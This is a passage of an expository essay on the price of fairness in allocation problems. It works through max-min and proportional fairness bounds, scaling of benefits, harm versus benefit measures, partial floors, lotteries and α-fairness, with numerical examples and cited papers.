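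The three-link network also reaches this bound. Suppose each unit of traffic on a short route is worth 10 units of benefit, while traffic on a long route is still worth 1. The largest total is now 30. Max-min fairness still gives each client a rate of 1/3, for a total of 32/3, or about 10.7. The loss is 64.4 per cent, the value the formula gives.

In other problems the formula overstates the loss. For example, ten people might share a machine for an hour, each with a job that would take the whole hour. Nine of the jobs are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 100. The utilitarian optimum gives the tenth person the hour, for a total of 100. Max-min fairness gives everyone six minutes, which yields 10 for the tenth person and 0.1 for each of the others, or 10.9 in total. The loss is 89.1 per cent, while the formula allows a loss of up to 96.4 per cent.

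The formula gives too high a figure here because its proof assigns the largest maximum to every person who benefits under the utilitarian optimum. This is accurate for the network, where all the short routes are equally valuable, but far off when only one person has much to gain.

Step 5 of the proof leads to a sharper bound. It shows that the fractions of their maxima that people receive can't add up to more than n + 1 − 1/φ. Call this number y. The most valuable way to use it is to give the y people with the largest maxima everything they could get, so the largest total is at most S(y), the sum of the y largest maxima. (If y isn't a whole number, the last person counts in part.) Max-min fairness yields at least φ times the sum of all the maxima, and φ equals 1/(n + 1 − y). The loss is therefore at most

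1 − S(n) / ((n + 1 − y) × S(y)),

for whichever y between 1 and n makes (n + 1 − y) × S(y) largest. This bound is tight for every list of maxima. Here is how it compares with the earlier formula for ten people, nine of whom have a maximum of 1.

| Tenth person's maximum | Highest possible loss | Limit from the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 81.0% | 93.7% |
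| 100 | 89.1% | 96.4% |
| no limit | approaches 90% | approaches 96.7% |

The 90 per cent in the last row is the crude estimate of 1 − 1/n. Taking turns guarantees everyone 1/n of their own maximum, whatever the maxima are, and no decision can achieve more than the sum of all the maxima, so the loss is always below 1 − 1/n. This estimate was higher than necessary for equal maxima, but it is the best limit available when one person has far more to gain than the rest.

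The loss is largest when one person can gain far more than everyone else. In the example with ten jobs, the fair division moves 54 minutes from the tenth person to the others, six to each. If all the jobs were worth the same, total benefit would not change, because the others would gain exactly what the tenth person lost. When the tenth job is worth 100, the tenth person loses 90 units and the others gain 0.9 between them. If two people had large maxima, the loss would be smaller, because some of the time taken from one would go to the other.

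The assumption of equal maxima matters most for small groups. For two people, dropping it raises the limit on the loss from 11.1 to 50 per cent. For a million people, the limit is close to 100 per cent either way, because the share of the benefit guaranteed to remain only falls from about four millionths to one millionth.

### Can everyone's maximum count as 1?

Analysts can easily make all the maxima equal by dividing each person's benefit by that person's own maximum before adding the benefits up. Bertsimas and colleagues call the assumption of equal maxima "not overly restrictive" because analysts commonly scale benefits this way to make comparisons between people meaningful. Whether the scaling is legitimate depends on what the numbers measured before it was applied.

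Rescaling each person's ratings so that their favourite option counts as 1 is reasonable when the ratings have no common unit. Suppose one colleague rates possible meeting times from 0 to 5 and another rates them from 0 to 100. Adding the raw ratings would give the second person twenty times as much influence for no reason, while counting each person's favourite time as 1 gives them equal influence. This is a convention for treating people equally when nobody knows how much each of them cares, and it doesn't show that they care equally about the meeting.

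Scaling is also harmless when the maxima are already close to equal, since it then changes very little.

It is not legitimate when the unit already allows comparison, as years of life, money and minutes of delay do. Suppose a hospital can divide a limited supply of a drug between two patients, and the benefit is proportional to the dose. The full supply would give the first patient 40 more years of life and the second one more year.

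| Rule | First patient | Second patient | Total years | Loss in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 40 | 0 | 40 | – |
| Equal fractions of each maximum | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 48.8% |
| Equal numbers of years | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 95.1% |

Scaling each patient's maximum to 1 hides the loss. Every way of dividing the whole supply then has a total of 1, so an equal split appears to lose nothing, although it loses 19.5 years of life. The theorem for equal maxima is still true of the scaled numbers, but its limit of 11.1 per cent does not apply to the loss in years of life.

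Scaling can therefore enter both the promise and the measure of the loss, and each use needs its own justification. A hospital might have good reasons of fairness to promise each patient the same fraction of what treatment could do for them. Those reasons don't justify also dividing by each patient's maximum benefit when reporting how many years patients lose under the promise.

An extra thousand dollars usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, which is a good reason to convert money into some measure of well-being before adding it up. But dividing each person's gain by the most they could gain doesn't do this. It would count a gain of $1,000 to someone who could gain at most $1,000 as equal to a gain of $100,000 to someone who could gain at most $100,000, regardless of which of them was poor.

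The last row of the patients' table shows what happens when the floor itself is in years instead of fractions. Bertsimas and colleagues give a bound for this case in their 2012 paper. It depends on R, the largest maximum divided by the smallest. For two people under max-min fairness, it comes to

1 − 8R/(2R + 1)².

The loss is 11.1 per cent when R is 1, 36 per cent when R is 2 and 95.1 per cent when R is 40, and it approaches 100 per cent as R grows. Two people can never lose more than half of the total under a floor in fractions, but they can lose almost all of it under a floor in years, dollars or minutes. This is because a floor in years makes the hospital keep giving the drug to the patient it barely helps until that patient has gained as many years as the other.

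A weakness specific to floors in fractions is that they depend on options nobody uses. In the earlier example, two people share a machine for an hour, and the first person's job takes half an hour. Max-min fairness gave that person 20 minutes. If the first person also has a second job just like the first, the whole hour would be worth 2 units to them, and equal fractions of each maximum now mean half an hour each. The first person finishes the original job and never starts the second, but they get ten extra minutes, at the other person's expense, because they have it.

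In bargaining theory, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the principle that unused options shouldn't affect the outcome. Bertsimas and colleagues recount the classic result that no rule for two people can satisfy this principle together with several other attractive ones. Max-min fairness in fractions generalises a rule that instead satisfies *monotonicity*, the requirement that nobody loses out when the options become more favourable to them. Without independence, people have a reason to exaggerate how much they could gain, unless the decision-maker already knows.

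In air traffic, the bound on the loss depends on whether delay is counted by flight or by passenger. In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues treat four large airlines as the stakeholders and measure each airline's benefit as the delay it avoids compared with the FAA's usual schedule-based priorities. When they count flight delay, airlines of similar size have practically equal maximum benefits, so no scaling is necessary and the loss is at most 36 per cent, the bound for four people. When they count passenger delay, the maxima differ, because a minute saved on a full flight counts for more than one saved on an empty flight. If one airline could then gain up to twice as much as another, their bound for max-min fairness in passenger-minutes would be 60.5 per cent.

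The choice of stakeholder matters even more. The four airlines in the study together operate about 4,000 flights a day. If each flight, instead of each airline, counted as a stakeholder with the same maximum, the limit would rise from 36 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

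## Why do the two ways of counting give different answers?

A fairness rule can eliminate nearly all of the achievable benefit while less than doubling the total harm. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with two people to show what can go wrong when the outcome set is not convex. The decision-maker can give all the resources to either person or split them. Whoever gets everything has a benefit of 1, and the other person has 0. If the resources are split, each person has only a tiny benefit, say 0.01. Something similar can happen in a mobile network when two phones transmit at once and interfere severely with each other.

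Max-min fairness requires the split, so total benefit falls from 1 to 0.02, a loss of 98 per cent. The 11.1 per cent limit for two people doesn't apply, because there are no options between the three. We can instead count harm, measured as the amount by which each person's benefit falls short of 1.

| Option | Benefits | Total benefit | Harms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to one person | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
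| Split | 0.01 each | 0.02 | 0.99 each | 1.98 |

A cap of 0.99 on harm forces the same split, which makes total harm 1.98 times its minimum. If the benefit from splitting shrinks toward zero, the loss of benefit approaches 100 per cent, but the ratio of total harm to its minimum stays below 2, as the factor-n bound requires for two people.

The split loses 0.98 units on either count. The two figures differ because they compare this amount with different totals. If each person's harm is a fixed level minus their benefit, then

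efficiency loss = (price − 1) × (smallest total harm / largest total benefit).

In the two-person example both totals are 1, so a price of 1.98 means losing 98 per cent of the benefit. A low price in harm therefore guarantees a small loss of benefit only if the utilitarian optimum does much more good than harm.

Zero is usually the best outcome for a person when we count harm and the worst when we count benefit. The relative increase in harm becomes very large when the utilitarian optimum is almost harmless, while the loss of benefit approaches 100 per cent when the capped decision provides almost no benefit. This is one reason to heed Sun and colleagues' warning that results about dividing goods don't necessarily hold for chores.

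### Moving the zero

In the example with ten people and two plans, a cap of 7 quadrupled total harm, from 10 units to 40. The loss of benefit depends on how much well-being each person has before the harm is subtracted.

| Starting benefit per person | Total under plan A | Total under plan B | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −10 | 150% |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 90 | 60 | 33.3% |
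| 100 | 990 | 960 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 9,960 | 0.3% |

The cap causes 30 extra units of harm in every row, and the harm ratio is always 4. The percentage loss in welfare depends on the starting level, so someone can make the loss look small by choosing a high starting level or large by choosing a low one. The first row shows a loss of more than 100 per cent, which is possible because some benefits are negative.

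The ratio of total harm with the cap to total harm without it also depends on what counts as zero harm. When ten flights were waiting for the wind to change, a cap on each flight's delay raised the total delay from 5 hours to 20, a ratio of 4. If every flight lasts two hours and passengers care about the whole time from scheduled departure to landing, the totals are 25 and 40 hours. The ratio falls to 1.6, although the cap still adds 15 hours in total.

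The same ambiguity arises in machine learning, where engineers usually train a system to minimise a *loss*, a measure of how bad its errors are. If a fairness rule reduces a classifier's accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent, its errors triple while its correct answers fall by about 2 per cent. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, argues that there is no clearly neutral way to turn losses into benefits. The obvious method is to subtract each loss from a number β (beta) larger than any possible loss, but the choice of β is arbitrary. Some common losses, such as squared error, have no upper limit, so no β is large enough.

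A system that minimises total harm under a cap makes the same decision whether its operator counts harm under the cap or benefit above the corresponding floor, so β affects only the reported loss. Cousins shows that this doesn't generally hold for rules that lie between minimising the total and helping only the worst-off. Suppose one plan harms two people by 0 and 4 units, another harms each by 3, and the rule is to maximise the product of their benefits. With β = 5, the products are 5 × 1 = 5 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the first plan wins. With β = 4.2, they are 0.84 and 1.44, so the second wins.

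Researchers measuring the loss from fairness face this choice whenever the people involved want to minimise something. In *Price of Fairness in Two-Agent Single-Machine Scheduling Problems*, Agnetis, Chen and colleagues (2018) study two parties who share a machine. One wants to minimise the sum of its jobs' completion times, and the other wants to minimise how late its latest job is. The researchers had to propose a definition of benefit for such parties before proving any bounds.

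### Can a measure do without a zero?

Computer scientists met the same problem when they judged methods that find approximate solutions. Suppose every corridor in a museum must have a guard in the room at one end or the other, and the museum wants to guard as few rooms as possible. Minimising the number of guarded rooms is the same as maximising the number of unguarded ones. A well-known method never guards more than twice the minimum number of rooms. But if the museum has 100 rooms and the minimum is 50, the method may guard all 100. This is within the factor of 2, yet it leaves no room unguarded when 50 could have been. *Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) calls this the most blatant case of a general defect in such ratios, which change when someone adds a constant to the quantity or reverses its sign.

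Their remedy is to measure where a decision lies between the worst and the best available:

(worst total − total of this decision) / (worst total − best total).

This measure gives 1 for the best decision and 0 for the worst, and its value is the same whether we count harm or benefit. Ausiello and Paschos cite a proof that no measure based only on a decision's own value and the best value can achieve this.

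The new measure also has a weakness, because adding a plan that nobody would choose can change the score. In the ten-person example, plan B is the worst available plan, so it scores 0. If somebody adds a plan that harms everyone by 100 units, the worst total becomes 1,000 and plan B scores 960 / 990, or 97 per cent, even though the cap still causes 30 extra units of harm. Finding the worst option can also be as hard as finding the best, as in the problem of planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The measure is more useful if a real alternative, such as the current practice, replaces the worst option, but choosing that alternative also sets the scale's zero point.

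### What has to be comparable

A ratio of totals requires more information about people's welfare than the decision does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison: who is better off (*level*), how one person's gain compares with another's loss (*unit*), and whether someone's welfare is positive or negative (*zero*).

Minimising total harm requires only that units of harm be comparable between people. If an analyst adds 100 to one person's harm under every plan, all the totals rise by 100 and their order stays the same. Max-min fairness requires comparable levels of harm, because the analyst has to identify the worst-off person. A common cap also requires comparable levels, because it treats two people at the limit as equally badly off. Choosing the plan with the least total harm under a common cap therefore requires both comparable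 units and comparable levels.

| Task | Comparison required |
|---|---|
| Minimise the total | units |
| Find the worst-off person | levels |
| Minimise the total under a common cap | units and levels |
| State the loss as an amount | units |
| State the loss as a ratio or a share | units and a zero that isn't arbitrary |

Ratios are meaningful only on a scale whose zero is not arbitrary. For example, a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, a ratio of 1.36.

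Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, point out that shifting or rescaling numbers that only express preferences doesn't change what anyone prefers. A percentage loss calculated from such numbers is therefore arbitrary. For example, someone who rates meeting times from 0 to 5 could express the same preferences with ratings from 5 to 10. Moving from their best time to their worst would then be a 50 per cent loss instead of a 100 per cent loss. The percentage is meaningful only under a convention, such as counting everyone's worst option as 0.

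Even meaningful units, such as years of life, may not determine what counts as zero. Cao and colleagues give the example of allocating donor kidneys in a country where 43,617 patients joined the waiting list in 2021 and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Suppose, using invented round figures, that 40,000 patients would each live 5 more years without a transplant. The most efficient allocation adds 250,000 years, and a fairer one adds 200,000.

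| What the hospital system counts | Efficient allocation | Fairer allocation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained from transplants | 250,000 | 200,000 | loss of 20% |
| All remaining years of life | 450,000 | 400,000 | loss of 11.1% |
| Years short of 30 more per patient | 750,000 | 800,000 | price of 1.07 |

All three descriptions are accurate, and in each of them the patients lose 50,000 years of life.

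### Setting gains against harms

Many decisions help most people a little and hurt a few people a lot. Suppose a traffic tool can reroute flights so that 180 of them arrive ten minutes earlier and one arrives four hours later. This saves 1,800 minutes and adds 240 minutes of delay, for a net gain of 1,560 minutes, or 26 hours. The operator forbids any change that delays a flight by more than three and a half hours, and the only other option is to keep the current schedule.

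| What the operator counts | Reroute | Leave schedule alone | Reported cost of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net minutes saved | 1,560 | 0 | loss of 100% |
| Minutes late compared with the current schedule | 240 | 0 | none |
| Minutes late compared with each flight's earliest possible arrival | 240 | 1,800 | price of 7.5 |
| Total journey time, if each flight now takes two hours | 20,160 | 21,720 | price of 1.08 |

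In the second row, the 180 flights that could have arrived earlier don't count as harmed. Leaving the schedule alone then causes the least harm, so the cap rules out nothing the operator would have chosen. This is a coherent moral position if a missed gain isn't a harm. In the third row, a missed gain counts as a harm, and the resulting factor of 7.5 is well within the factor-n limit of 181. Neither that limit nor the max-min theorem applies to the first row, because one flight's harm offsets the other flights' gains.

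When the only permitted decision is to do nothing, and doing nothing counts as zero, the cap always loses 100 per cent of the net benefit, however large that benefit is. The amount lost grows with the number of people and the size of their gains. If 1,800 flights could arrive ten minutes earlier, the cap would lose 296 hours instead of 26. If 180 flights could each save an hour, it would lose 176. The loss is finite for any given number of flights and any given limit on their gains, but no single upper bound holds for every case.

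### Which figure to report

Cost–benefit analysts prefer differences to ratios for a similar reason. Suppose a public project produces $100 million in benefits, costs $80 million in wages, and gives jobs to unemployed people, which is worth another $30 million. If analysts count the $30 million as a benefit, the benefit–cost ratio is 130 / 80, or about 1.6. If they subtract it from the costs, the ratio is 100 / 50, or 2. The net benefit is $50 million either way. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences uses the case of unemployed workers to explain why the difference is more meaningful than the ratio, and Syracuse University's *Lecture # 24* lists the same advantage for net present value, the difference between benefits and costs in today's money. *Advice on Guidance* (Blomquist, 2025) endorses a warning in draft US guidance on regulation that benefit–cost ratios "are not meaningful indicators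 of net benefits".

The amount is therefore the safest figure for a cap as well, as long as people's gains and losses share a common unit. It can also be compared directly with what the cap achieves. In the traffic example, the cap spares one flight a four-hour delay and adds a total of 30 hours of delay to the other 180 flights. The net figure of 26 hours leaves out this exchange, so an operator should report both the delay avoided and the delay added.

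A ratio of harms is informative when zero harm is a real state, such as no deaths or no delay, and nobody's gain offsets anyone else's harm. It is useful for comparing hospitals or airports of different sizes. A share of benefit makes sense when people are dividing something they don't yet have, such as bandwidth or machine time, because getting none is a natural zero and nobody can end up with less. In either case, the report should say what counts as zero.

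The two figures can be far apart when a system uses predictions to allocate a scarce resource. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) defines both a multiplicative and an additive price, and counts benefit as the number of people who receive the resource and turn out to need it. It shows that the multiplicative price can be unbounded under max-min fairness between groups if the system knows much more about one group than another.

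Suppose a clinic has 1,000 appointments for two groups of 50,000 people, each with 1,000 who are ill, and an AI system picks who gets them. In the first group, 90 per cent of the people it picks are ill. It has no useful information about the second group, so only 2 per cent of the people it picks there are ill. Without a fairness rule, the first group gets every appointment and the clinic finds 900 ill people. To find equally many in each group, the clinic must give about 978 appointments to the second group and 22 to the first, and it finds only about 39 ill people in total.

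The number of ill people found falls by a factor of 23. If the clinic instead counts errors, meaning ill people it misses plus healthy people it gives appointments to, the total rises from 1,200 to about 2,920, a factor of only 2.4. The additive price is 861 fewer ill people found, which Bachmat and Livni Navon state as a share of the whole population, 0.86 per cent. That share cannot exceed 1 per cent here, because the clinic has appointments for only 1 per cent of the population.

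## How much is saved by loosening the cap or by randomising?

An operator can also set a cap between the tightest feasible one and no cap at all. For each feasible cap t, F(t) is the least achievable total harm, and its graph is the *cost curve* of protection. In the ten-person example, where plan A puts 10 units of harm on one person and plan B puts 4 on everyone, the curve has a single step, at a cap of 10, so loosening the cap slightly usually saves nothing.

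If the operator can mix plans, the saving grows gradually as the cap loosens instead of arriving in a single step. Suppose the same ten people face this decision every day and only their average harm matters. Suppose also that a third plan, C, puts 7 units on the first person and 1 on each of the others, for a total of 16.

| Cap on average harm | Best mix of days | Average total harm | Cost of the last unit of protection |
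|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all plan A | 10 | – |
| 9 | 2/3 A, 1/3 C | 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 1/3 A, 2/3 C | 14 | 2 |
| 7 | all plan C | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 2/3 C, 1/3 B | 24 | 8 |
| 5 | 1/3 C, 2/3 B | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | all plan B | 40 | 8 |

The first three units of protection add 2 units of total harm each, and the last three add 8 each. The harm added per unit never falls as the cap tightens if the outcome set is convex and the harms are too, meaning that an average of two decisions harms nobody more than the average of the two harms. For example, an even mix of the best decision for a cap of 10 and the best for a cap of 4 harms nobody by more than 7, and its total harm is at most halfway between their totals. The best decision for a cap of 7 must be at least as good as this mix. The same argument works for any two caps and any weights, so the curve between any two of its points never rises above the straight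 line joining them. An operator who knows the total harm at both ends therefore has an upper limit on the total harm for every cap in between.

The steepness of the curve is the rate at which total harm rises as the cap is tightened. In optimisation theory it is called the *Lagrange multiplier* of the cap, and most optimisation software calculates it along with the solution. Borwein and Zhu credit the economist David Gale with a rigorous proof that, in well-behaved convex problems, the multipliers are exactly the slopes of the curve. If the multiplier is 8 at the current cap, tightening the cap by one unit adds at least 8 units of total harm, and loosening it by one unit saves at most 8. At a bend, such as the cap of 7 in the table, every number from 2 to 8 is a valid multiplier.

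Instead of setting a cap, an operator could charge the system a fixed penalty for each unit of harm to the worst-off person. In a convex problem, every cap has a corresponding penalty. If the operator can't mix plans, some caps may not have one. Suppose plan C had a total of 30 instead of 16. Under a cap of 7, the system would still choose plan C, because plan B's total is 40. But it would choose plan A if the penalty were below 5 per unit and plan B if it were above 5, so no penalty would lead it to choose plan C.

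*The (Exact) Price of Cardinality for Indivisible Goods* (2025) studies limits on how many items each person may receive, and gives the largest possible loss of total welfare as a function of the limit. A decision-maker can then see how much welfare a stricter limit might lose before choosing one.

### Partial floors

When an operator counts benefit instead of harm, loosening the floor has a strong effect. Let φ again be the largest benefit that everyone can have at once, and suppose the operator guarantees everyone only a fraction r of φ. If the outcome set is convex, the operator can choose a mixture that puts weight r on the max-min outcome and weight 1 − r on the utilitarian optimum.

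1. Max-min fairness gives everyone at least φ and the utilitarian optimum gives everyone at least zero, so the mix gives everyone at least rφ.
2. The total benefit of the mix is r times the max-min total plus 1 − r times the largest total. The loss is therefore r times the loss under full max-min fairness.

The full loss is always below 100 per cent, so the loss from the partial floor is always below r. For example, guaranteeing everyone half of the best achievable minimum sacrifices less than half of the total benefit, whether there are ten people or a hundred million. The argument requires only that the outcome set is convex and benefits are never negative, so the maxima need not be equal.

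Under max-min fairness, the specialist with a 50-hour week spent an hour on each of the 49 hard problems and lost 96 per cent of the benefit. If each hard problem gets half an hour instead, the one-hour problems get 25.5 hours, and the loss is 48 per cent. No decision that meets the halved floor does better, so the limit is exact in this example. In other problems, the partial floor causes no loss. When two people shared a machine for an hour, the highest achievable floor was two thirds of each job, and the utilitarian optimum already met any floor up to one half.

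Bertsimas and colleagues note that an even average of the utilitarian, max-min and proportionally fair outcomes (the proportionally fair one maximises the product of people's benefits) comes within a factor of 3 of the best possible on each of the three criteria. They also point out that this average can be wasteful, because another decision may make some people better off and nobody worse off. An operator should therefore use the average to bound the loss, and then look for the best decision that meets the floor.

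*Redividing the Cake* (Segal-Halevi, 2016) proves the same kind of bound for dividing a varied resource such as land. Each person values the whole resource at 1, and the full floor is 1/n. A floor of r/n reduces the largest achievable total by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r), for any number of people. At r = 1 this bound is infinite, and Caragiannis and colleagues had already shown that the full floor can reduce the total by a factor on the order of √n.

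The proof mixes two divisions without a lottery. Suppose r is 1/2, the first division has the largest total, and the second gives everyone at least 1/n. Wherever Alice's piece in the first division overlaps Bob's piece in the second, Alice cuts the overlap into two parts that she values equally, and Bob takes the part he prefers. After every pair has done this, each person has at least half their value in the first division and at least half their value in the second.

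An example with 100 people shows how quickly the loss falls. Ten of them each care only about their own tenth of the cake, and the other 90 value every part equally. The largest total is 10, which requires giving all the cake to those ten. The table shows the factor by which each floor reduces the total, both in this example and in a larger one where 1,000 of a million people each want only their own thousandth.

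| Floor, as a share of 1/n | 100 people | 1,000,000 people | Limit for any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 5.0 | 83 | 100 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 500 | none |

For a million people, giving up a tenth of the guarantee reduces the welfare loss from a factor of 500 to a factor of 10. But the guarantee was already tiny. Half of 1/n is one two-millionth of the cake, and a limit on the loss does not establish whether a guarantee that small is worth having.

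Mixing can also be impossible. Suppose everyone must receive one connected piece of land, and one farmer owns a strip with ten fertile patches. Nine other people each want only a different one of the nine gaps between the patches. If each of them gets even a small part of their gap, the farmer can keep only one patch, a tenth of what the farmer had. With connected pieces, Segal-Halevi's bound for a partial floor is again on the order of √n.

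Partial protection saves less when the operator counts harm. Suppose the tightest feasible cap multiplies total harm by P. A cap that lies a share r of the way from the utilitarian optimum's largest individual harm to the tightest feasible cap then multiplies it by at most 1 + r(P − 1). P can be close to n, so this limit still grows with the number of people. If plan B puts 4 units on each of a million people and plan A puts 10 units on one of them, an even mix has a total of about 2 million units, 200,000 times the minimum of 10.

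### Expected harm and realised harm

An operator who faces a decision only once can't alternate between plans, but can choose between them by lottery. It then matters whether the cap limits each person's average harm before the draw (a *cap on expected harm*) or the harm each person actually suffers (a *cap on realised harm*).

Suppose there are only plans A and B and the cap is 7. If the cap is on expected harm, the operator may toss a fair coin to choose between them. The first person then faces 10 units or 4, an average of 7, and each of the others faces 0 or 4, an average of 2. The expected total is 25, or 2.5 times the minimum. If the cap is on realised harm, the operator must choose plan B, and the total is 40.

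Randomising saves nothing under a cap on realised harm. Every plan the lottery might select must meet the cap, so each has a total of at least F(t), and so does their average. The entire saving of 15 units in the example comes from capping only expected harm, which allows the coin toss to leave the first person with 10 units of harm half the time.

If the promise covers only each person's expected benefit, the savings can be very large. Two phones that interfered severely with each other lost 98 per cent of their total benefit when max-min fairness made them transmit at once. If a coin toss decides which phone transmits, each has an expected benefit of 1/2 and the total is as large as it can be, although one phone gets nothing. For indivisible goods, a lottery gives people the same expected benefits as dividing the goods would. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues,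 2019) cites worst-case results for guaranteeing each of n people 1/n of their value for the whole set. The guarantee can reduce total benefit by a factor of n − 1 + 1/n if the goods are indivisible, or about 99 for 100 people, but only by a factor on the order of √n if they are divisible.

*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) describes a "random martyr" rule that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of having to do all the chores. Each person's expected harm is 1/n of the harm of doing everything, so the rule meets the usual fair-share cap, even though one person always ends up doing all the chores.

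A lottery can't dilute every kind of harm. It helps only if most people escape the harm under each option. Cookson and colleagues give an example with three people and three options, such as sites for a landfill. Each option spares a different person and causes 1 unit of harm to each of the other two. In any lottery, at least one option has a probability of 1/3 or less, so the person it spares has an expected harm of at least 2/3.

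Philosophers disagree within *contractualism* about whether a limit on expected harm protects the person who loses the draw. Contractualism judges a rule by the strongest objection that any one person has to it, not by the sum of everyone's gains and losses. On the *ex ante* view, the strength of an objection depends on what the person could expect before the outcome was known. On the *ex post* view, it depends on the outcome itself, which, as Zameska describes it, counts in full regardless of its probability.

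The ex ante view can justify ordinary risks such as aviation and bridge building, which are almost certain to kill somebody eventually. A strict cap on realised harm would forbid both, even though nearly everyone benefits from them and each person's risk is small. The ex post view considers the harm a person actually bears. Someone who bears 10 units is not harmed any less because their average across the possible outcomes was 7. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge risky decisions by their outcomes.

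Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with both ex ante and ex post views. One objection to ex ante views is that they give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose plan A will put 10 units of harm on one of the ten people, but nobody knows which. Everyone's expected harm is 1, so the plan meets a cap of 7. If a test then identifies the person, their expected harm becomes 10 and the cap forbids the plan. The plan harms the same person either way, so an operator could comply with the cap by not running the test.

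Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with. An operator could do something similar by capping expected harm at 7 and allowing at most a 10 per cent chance that anyone bears more than 7. The lottery could then select plan A one time in ten, for an expected total of 37. This saves 3 units compared with the cap on realised harm, instead of the 15 saved by capping expected harm alone.

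A cap on expected harm protects people when harms are small, repeated and able to offset one another. If the operator tosses the coin for 100 separate decisions, the first person's average harm will be between 6.4 and 7.6 about 95 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for minutes of delay over a year of flights, but the cap does not protect somebody who loses a single draw for an operation they needed to survive.

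Protecting people in every realised outcome is also harder when decisions arrive one at a time. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies a decision-maker who divides a fixed budget among n people in turn. The decision-maker knows the odds but learns how much each person would benefit only when that person arrives, and can't take anything back. The benchmark is a "prophet" who pursues the same aim and knows everything in advance. If the aim is to maximise the lowest expected benefit, the decision-maker can always achieve half of what the prophet would. If the aim is to help whoever turns out worst off in each run, the guarantee falls to 1/n, which equal shares already achieve. If the decision-maker has to estimate the odds from past samples, the guarantee for the lowest expected benefit also falls to 1/n, however many samples there are.

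### Rules softer than a cap

Some systems build fairness into the quantity they maximise instead of setting a cap or floor. The best-known such rule is *proportional fairness*, which maximises the product of everyone's benefits. If the set of possible outcomes is convex, this rule selects the outcome from which no change produces total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses.

Suppose two people share a machine for an hour, and their jobs take 44 and 60 minutes. Proportional fairness gives each person half an hour, which completes 68 per cent of the first job and 50 per cent of the second, for a total of 1.18. Finishing the first job and then starting the second would bring the total to 1.27. The loss is 6.7 per cent, and Cao and colleagues prove that no problem with two people and equal maximum utilities has a larger one. The earlier bound from Bertsimas and colleagues allowed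 a loss of up to 8.6 per cent.

That earlier bound, for n people with equal maxima and a convex outcome set, is

1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

It is exact when √n is a whole number. The proof's main idea is easiest to see when the utilitarian optimum gives y people their full benefit of 1 and everyone else nothing.

1. Switching from the proportionally fair outcome to any other can't produce a positive sum of percentage changes. If pⱼ is person j's benefit under proportional fairness and uⱼ is their benefit under the alternative, the ratios uⱼ/pⱼ therefore add up to at most n.
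2. Applying this to the outcome in which one person gets 1 shows that everyone's pⱼ is at least 1/n.
3. Applying it to the utilitarian optimum shows that 1/pⱼ, summed over the y favoured people, is at most n. Their benefits pⱼ must then add up to at least y²/n.
4. The other n − y people have at least (n − y)/n between them. Dividing the combined benefit by the utilitarian total of y shows that proportional fairness keeps at least y/n + 1/y − 1/n. This is smallest when y = √n, which gives the bound.

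The table compares this rule with max-min fairness and with a floor at half the best achievable minimum. For two people, it uses Cao and colleagues' tighter figure.

| People | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness | Floor at half the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 11.1% | at most 5.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% | at most 18% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% | at most 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 99.9996% | at most 50% |

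In the worst case for a million people, proportional fairness keeps about 500 times as much benefit as max-min fairness, but still only 0.2 per cent of the total. The partial floor keeps far more. The advantage of proportional fairness over max-min fairness depends on everyone having the same maximum benefit. Cao and colleagues show that if one person can gain far more than the rest, the share of benefit kept under either rule can shrink in proportion to 1/n.

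Proportional fairness belongs to a family of rules called *α-fairness*, which maximise the sum of uⱼ^(1−α)/(1 − α), or the sum of the logarithms of uⱼ when α = 1. The parameter α (alpha) measures aversion to inequality. Setting it to 0 gives the utilitarian optimum, 1 gives proportional fairness, and ever larger values approach max-min fairness. In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues show that with equal maxima the loss is at most

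1 − min [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x],

where the minimum is over all x from 1 to n. The share of benefit that is certain to remain shrinks roughly like n^(−α/(α+1)). For a million people, the limit on the loss is about 98 per cent even at α = 0.5. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed examples that came within 0.005 of the bound on average, and within 0.023 in the worst case.

The communication network with three links, three short routes and two long ones shows what α does in a single problem.

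| Rule | Each short route | Each long route | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum (α = 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 2.64 | 12.1% |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 26.7% |
| α = 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.93 | 35.7% |
| Max-min fairness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 44.4% |

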